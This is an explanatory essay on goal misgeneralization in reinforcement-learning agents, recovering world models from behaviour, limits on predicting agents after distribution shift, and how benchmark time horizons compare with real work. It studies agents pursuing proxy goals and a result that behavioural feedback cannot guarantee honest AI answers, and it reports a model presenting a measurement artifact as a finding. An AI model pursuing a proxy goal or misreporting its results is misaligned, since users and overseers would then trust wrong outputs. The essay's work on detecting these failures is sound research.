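*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective Ũ if the two have exactly the same optimal policies under every condition that occurs in training. Ũ diverges substantially from U if, under some possible condition, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U.

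In CoinRun, U is getting the coin and Ũ is reaching the right-hand end. When the coin is always at the end, any policy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other, but when the coin is halfway along, a policy that is optimal for reaching the end may miss it. Friedl and colleagues don't define "very badly" numerically, so it could be hard to decide whether an agent that still gets 59% of the coins has done very badly.

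Their own example is an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. If every verdict in training is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit the training data equally well. The two objectives give different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Under the paper's definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is optimal for U under all the training conditions but, under new conditions, is optimal for some Ũ and performs very badly as measured by U. Lemma 1 states that if training could produce any agent that is optimal in training, and the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, training may produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal.

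The lemma shows what is possible but not how likely it is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and Langosco and colleagues expect them to favour goals that depend on simpler features or bring more frequent rewards. The definition is also about behaviour, so it doesn't settle which of the three explanations is right. For example, an agent with the right goal and a false belief can behave optimally for Ũ without pursuing Ũ.

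### How many levels must separate the goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a few training levels are "distinguishing", meaning that they separate the true goal from the proxy, an unintended goal that usually goes with it. For example, moving the cheese out of the corner of a maze usually makes the level distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner".

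Ordinary training maximises the average reward over all training levels. Suppose the reward in each level is at most 1 and only 1% of levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible on the other 99%, so its average reward is within 0.01 of the best. Training that stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best could therefore produce this mouse. The paper's first theorem shows that, in general, if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than training's margin of error, ε, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment.

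In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret in this study is the best achievable reward minus the agent's reward. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels, even if they were rare to begin with.

The second theorem guarantees that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its reward on any mix of the same levels is within ε of the best possible. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could be optimal in all of them and have a worst-case regret of zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every level.

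The researchers tested ordinary training in three environments, with distinguishing levels making up anything from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
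| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, agents did badly by the true goal on levels that distinguish it from the proxy, but they still scored highly on the proxy, so they hadn't lost their skills. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. With cheese in the corner, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, but ordinary training failed. The best results came from ACCEL, whose adversary stores high-regret levels and makes small edits to them. When the researchers gave it the exact regret for each level, it worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested.

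In practice, the adversary has to estimate regret, for instance from the highest reward the agent has earned on a level. On the keys-and-chests task, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. An agent rarely earns a high reward by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate missed how much better the agent could have done. If training started without distinguishing levels, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits created some. The approach also needs a correct reward signal for the true goal in those rare levels.

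These results support the first explanation, a wrong goal with a sound model, at least for moving through a maze. Changing the share of distinguishing levels changed where the mouse went but not its ability to get there. The explanation fits less well with a test that put the cheese in 122 different places in one maze. Some of the mice reached it in some places but not others, and they reached it in more places when the method was better or the share of distinguishing levels was larger. A mouse that had learned "go to the corner" would ignore the cheese everywhere. These mice seem to have learned to respond to cheese only in certain places, which looks more like a patchy model or patchy perception.

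### Predicting the goal from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether one can predict which goal an agent will adopt when training allows several. They trained 298 agents to reach objects in mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one kind of object and others on two in succession, and some training mazes also contained a second object that earned no reward. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs and including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on as a goal, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 attempts per pair.

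The researchers first checked whether the agents' choices were consistent, which training had not required. They gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices between held-out pairs. For the 108 agents trained without a second object in the maze, the scores correctly predicted which object was chosen more often 89.73% of the time.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent still valued the features it had learned to value in the first stage of training after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share them. If the two goals did share a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it learned to value the second goal's new feature less than it otherwise would have.

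Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method that they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent's preferences with ten numbers and simulates how each stage of training changes them. In a simplified version, an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and the agent reaches a lone object with probability

eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

Training on an object raises the values of its two features by equal amounts until v reaches a fixed target, such as 2.

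| Training so far | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| red diamond only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the first stage, a red diamond is worth 1 because it is red. The second stage has to add only 1 more, which it splits evenly between red and diamond. The red cross is then worth 2.5 and the red diamond 2, so the agent still prefers the red cross to the object it trained on last. The full method also lets some features gain value faster than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another.

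The method used 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, and it predicted their choices better than the alternatives that Brown and Young tried. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and they trained each agent only once.

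The scores describe what an agent goes towards, but not why. An agent that trained on red crosses and goes to a blue cross may value crosses, or it may fail to tell the two apart. The method gives the same score whether the cause is the agent's goal or its perception. This doesn't matter for predicting behaviour in these mazes, but it would for anyone using the agent's choices to find out what it believes.

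### Extracting a model from an agent with the wrong goal

Planning works out a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues point out that their extraction procedure covers the remaining case, working out the model from a policy and a goal. An investigator who is wrong about the goal can therefore get the wrong model.

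Take a robot that always turns left, whatever goal it receives. In the bets about the storeroom door, turning left goes with "at most k" successes. Algorithm 1, as Richens and colleagues write it out, starts at k = 1 and stops the first time the robot turns left. It therefore stops immediately and returns

(1 − ½)/N = 1/(2N)

for every transition in the building. With ten attempts per bet, that is 0.05. In a building with 20 states, the 20 estimates for each state and action then add up to exactly 1. The result looks like a proper model of a building where every action is equally likely to lead anywhere. With a hundred attempts, the estimates would add up to 0.1, which would at least show that something was wrong.

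A robot that pursued its goals faithfully but believed that no transition ever happened would make the same choices as a robot that completely disregarded the goal, so the procedure can't distinguish between them.

This doesn't contradict the extraction theorem, which assumes low regret on the stated goals. For a door that opens 30% of the time, the robot that always turns left has a regret of 0.97 on the bet with k = 0, and the theorem then allows an error of up to 0.85. If an agent's regret is low on all the bets, the estimates are good whatever the agent is pursuing. The danger is that someone checks the agent's regret on its training tasks, assumes it will pursue other goals equally faithfully, and runs the procedure on those other goals.

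A partly wrong goal is harder to notice. Suppose the robot knows that the door opens 30% of the time, but values turning left as much as an extra 25 percentage points of its chance of success. It turns left whenever the chance of "at most k" is above 0.375. With ten attempts, this first happens at k = 2, where the chance is 0.383, so the procedure returns 0.15. A robot that had no such preference but believed the door opened 20% of the time would make the same choice on every bet.

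The investigator can tell these two robots apart by swapping the turns, so that turning right goes with "at most k". The robot with the false belief still switches at k = 2, but the robot that prefers left now switches at k = 3, which changes the estimate to 0.25.

Swapping doesn't help if the robot's extra preference is about the door itself. Suppose the robot likes being in the storeroom, so it favours bets on more successes, and this preference counts for 35 percentage points. It switches at k = 4 either way, just as a robot would if it believed the door opened 40% of the time.

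The variant that Richens and colleagues give for recovering an agent's own model, true or not, might seem better suited to narrow agents, whose models may be wrong off-distribution. Its assumption is

P_M(success | π) ≥ (1 − δ) · max P_M(success | π′),

where M is the agent's model and the maximum is over all policies π′.

But "success" on both sides of the inequality means success at the investigator's stated goal, so the variant requires the agent to have that goal. The robot that prefers left has an accurate model, and according to that model it gives up 38% of its best achievable chance of success at k = 2. An investigator who assumed that the robot was nearly optimal for the stated goal, according to its own model, would wrongly conclude that it underestimates how often the door opens.

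Savage's theorem can recover an agent's beliefs and preferences together because it makes strong assumptions about the agent's rationality and starts from the agent's complete ranking of the available actions. A policy shows only which action the agent ranks first.

### An open goal, an open model or both

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the end, so training didn't determine whether the agent's goal was to reach the coin or the end of the level. It left much less uncertainty about running and jumping, since every level tested those. Training also left part of the agent's world model undetermined, because the agent never saw what happens when it touches a coin in the middle of a level. An agent that runs past such a coin may not have the coin as its goal, or may never have learned that touching it there ends the level with a reward. Both uncertainties come from the same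 gap in training, so in this case they aren't really competing explanations.

In other cases, the evidence sometimes favours one explanation, either an open goal or a faulty world model. The mice kept their navigation skills while their destination changed with the training levels, which suggests an open goal. The agent that tried to collect keys from its own inventory display had a faulty model, whatever its goal. An open goal can't explain the failures in *AnyGoal* either, because the researchers supplied each goal.

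Each of these cases is informative because the researchers already knew a lot about either the agent's goal or its world model. When both come from the same narrow training, a false belief can offset a difference in goals, so many combinations of goal and world model fit the same choices. Observing more choices helps only if they come from situations where those combinations lead to different actions, such as a level with a coin halfway along and a wall that the agent must go left to get around.

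## What narrow test results allow one to predict about capability

Suppose a delivery robot has passed every test on the ground floor, and its owners want to know how it will do upstairs. They could expect too much by assuming that whatever got it through the tests will work anywhere, or too little by assuming that it can do only what someone has tested, or only what someone can explain.

### A limit on general agents

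Richens and colleagues use their theorem to argue that the capability of general agents is limited. A broadly competent agent must have an accurate world model, so training such an agent is at least as hard as learning that model, and possibly much harder. Real environments are hard to model because they are complex and open to outside influences, because data are limited, and because hidden factors can make it unclear what causes what.

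The error bound shows roughly how large this limit is. Suppose a door opens on half of all pushes, but the available data are too poor for anyone to estimate this probability to within 0.1. A robot that kept its regret at or below 0.5 on all goals up to some depth greater than 101 (enough for 50 pushes) would reveal the probability more accurately than that. Training on those data alone therefore cannot guarantee such a robot, although it might produce one by luck.

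Chance events alone don't make an environment unlearnable. Nobody can predict a coin toss, but the probability of heads is easy to learn.

Richens and colleagues expect an agent that can't learn the dynamics in advance to need some learning on the job. That learning can go no faster than the agent's interactions with the environment. Estimating a door's probability to within roughly 0.05 takes about 100 pushes. A robot could do that in an hour or two, but if each attempt took a growing season, 100 attempts would take a century.

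This argument covers only agents with low regret over a wide range of deep goals. It sets no upper limit on narrow skill, and Richens and colleagues cite AI systems that solve prediction tasks in domains that people can't yet model. One of these systems, AlphaFold 3 (Abramson and colleagues, 2024), predicts the three-dimensional structures that proteins form with other molecules. It takes a list of molecules and outputs their structure without having to predict how they move into place.

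AlphaFold 3 can predict molecular structures without accurately simulating how the molecules move, so anyone who thought such a simulation was necessary would have underestimated it. But its success doesn't show that it could plan a long series of experiments on living cells. That would require knowing how cells respond to each intervention, which its task doesn't test.

### Same record, opposite choices

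Even a competent agent with a world model can become unpredictable when its environment changes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can infer about such an agent's choices. They assume that the agent picks the decision that is best according to its own causal model, and that this model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results in that environment, but not the model.

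Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, also labelled 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer can't tell which type a patient is. After training, the AI will treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The table shows whether each treatment works, first in training and then with the second drug according to two models the AI might have.

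| Patient type | Level in training | Training: treatment 0 / 1 | Second drug, model A: 0 / 1 | Second drug, model B: 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Success rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

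Both models fit the training data perfectly, but an AI with model A will choose treatment 1 for people on the second drug, and an AI with model B will choose treatment 0. The models disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never at level 1 in training.

The AI's later performance is just as uncertain as its choice. If model A is true and the AI has model B, it will cure 20% of patients when it could have cured 80%, a regret of 0.75. Nobody could have predicted this from its training record, because its decisions there were optimal.

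Bellot and colleagues calculate how strongly the AI could prefer one treatment over the other. Among the 40% of patients already at level 1, treatment 1 works every time and treatment 0 works half the time, so this group adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to treatment 1's lead in the overall success rate. For the other 60%, the AI might believe anything from "only treatment 0 works" to "only treatment 1 works", which changes the lead by up to 0.6 in either direction. The lead could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

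In a simple case like this, let q be the share of patients already in the new condition, and let g be treatment 1's lead among them. The observer can be sure that the AI will choose treatment 1 only if

qg > 1 − q.

With a lead of 0.5, q would have to be above two thirds. The paper's first theorem generalises this condition and proves it is exact. Whenever the condition fails for every pair of decisions, there are models that fit all the observed behaviour and favour different decisions, so a cleverer analysis of the same data wouldn't help.

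### What makes an agent more predictable

The range depends on what the observer knows about the change and the AI. Bellot and colleagues give these figures for variations on the same example.

| Situation | Possible lead of treatment 1 in the AI's model |
|---|---|
| The second drug fixes blood pressure at level 1 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The same, but the AI's model is only roughly right about training | −0.55 to 0.88 |
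| The same, but the AI pursues a proxy that is met in at least 90% of good outcomes | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| 90% of new patients are at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 to 1 |
| Something about blood pressure will change, but nobody knows what | −1 to 1 |

The true range for new patients at level 1, in the fourth row, may be narrower than the one listed, because Bellot and colleagues don't claim that this bound is exact. In the last row, the training record gives no information about the AI's choice. The range would also be −1 to 1 without any assumption about how the AI's goal relates to the measured outcome, so possible goal misgeneralization makes prediction harder even if the AI's world model is accurate.

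More environments can narrow the range. If the AI's model is also grounded in an environment where patients take the second drug, the observer can tell which treatment it will prefer. Knowledge of causes can also narrow the range. Suppose the AI and the observer both know that nothing hidden influences both blood pressure and recovery. The other 60% of patients should then respond to the second drug just as the first 40% did, which puts treatment 1's lead at exactly 0.5. Bellot and colleagues use a milder version of this assumption and still get a narrower range. But the assumption is false in both model A and model B, so the observer would have to get it from knowledge of medicine, not from watching the AI.

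An evaluator could ask the AI what it believes, and the answers may often be honest. But Friedl and colleagues proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honest answers, even if all the feedback is correct.

### Hours of work and depth of goals

The extraction theorem needs goals with many steps, so long tasks might seem to be the evidence it calls for. The best-known measure of long tasks is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task, measured by how long people typically take, that an AI model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation, which evaluates AI models, calculates it. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic curve to each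 model's results. If success depends on the logarithm of the human time t, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the time horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

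A goal's depth doesn't depend on how long the work takes. A day-long programming job may have a single stated goal, such as a program that eventually passes its tests, and that goal has depth 1. The programmer may set many sub-goals along the way, but the theorem counts only those in the goal that the investigator states and scores. A bet on 50 pushes of a door has depth 101, though at ten seconds a push the robot would finish in under ten minutes.

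A 50% success rate also doesn't give a useful ceiling on regret. It limits average regret to 0.5, because the best achievable chance of success is at most 1. But a model could reach 50% by always completing half of the tasks and never completing the rest. If the rest are possible, its worst-case regret is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

METR's tasks also vary much less than the theorem requires. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR results for 228 tasks, whereas there were 20,000 bets for a building with only 20 states and 5 actions. METR also didn't design its tasks so that the right choice would change when some probability crossed a threshold.

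So a long time horizon doesn't by itself meet the theorem's conditions. It is still good evidence that a model knows a lot about how software behaves, since it is hard to see how else the model could finish a day's programming. But this evidence has no error bound and doesn't automatically extend to other kinds of work.

Predicting performance on longer software tasks from performance on shorter ones is safer, but it also has problems. Fithian found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons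 by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 12-hour horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

Forecasters have worried that their predictions are too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, one model's time horizon was already estimated at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. But the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR has since changed its tasks, so it is hard to tell how far off the forecast was.

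### Test scores and real work

Horizons look much shorter when the tasks come from people's actual jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

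The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They stress that this isn't 65% of the way to automation, because the models may be meeting the easier requirements, and every piece of their work would have needed revision or been rejected.

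In one of the failures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment but misread the result. It set the answer-length limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented this as a key finding about those models' abilities. An evaluator who tested only whether Astra could write and run the code would have missed the problem.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so even the best benchmark results don't show that a model is ready to do this work.

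METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff saw no use in any of the evaluations that AI models designed for them.

These results are a poor guide to what models will never do. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task from their tests because a model could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, so models fail every remaining task partly because of how the tasks were chosen. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent now matches paid professionals on 15.8% of a set of real freelance projects, up from 2.5% when the benchmark came out.

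### A worked judgement

Suppose engineers test a delivery robot in the building where it trained. They send it from reception to each of ten ground-floor rooms, 30 times each, with the main corridor always open. It completes all 270 errands to nine of the rooms and 15 of the 30 errands to the archive, for an overall success rate of 95%. They also offer it the ten bets on ten pushes of the storeroom door. Their records show that the door opens 30% of the time, and the robot picks the more likely side in every bet.

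| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It will succeed on about 95% of errands like these | established | 300 runs under the same conditions, spread evenly over the rooms |
| Its choices contain a good estimate for the storeroom door | established | the ten bets place p between about 0.26 and 0.355 |
| It can go directly between the nine rooms | likely | it uses the same corridors, but may have memorised routes from reception |
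| It has at least a partial model of the ground floor | likely | a set of fixed rules could also produce these results |
| It is to blame for the failures at the archive | unknown | the archive door may open only half the time |
| It can find its way upstairs | unknown | no test took place there |
| It will choose a sensible route if the main corridor closes | unknown | many models that fit the tests disagree about this |
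| It will find a person who has changed rooms | unknown | in every test, the person was in the room on the label |

The first claim is about an average, and the engineers know less about any single room. If the robot failed on 10% of errands to the kitchen, it would still have about a 4% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row there.

Testers should also be careful when predicting success on longer errands. If each leg succeeded 95% of the time independently, an errand with ten legs would succeed about 60% of the time. But errands that avoid the archive might succeed much more often, and the robot might fail completely if it can't keep track of which legs it has finished.

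The engineers would learn little about the unknown claims from another 300 runs that start at reception. They would learn more by recording how often the archive door opens, starting some errands in other rooms and closing the main corridor for a day. They should also send the robot upstairs before deciding that it can't work there, because none of its results so far are evidence that it can't.
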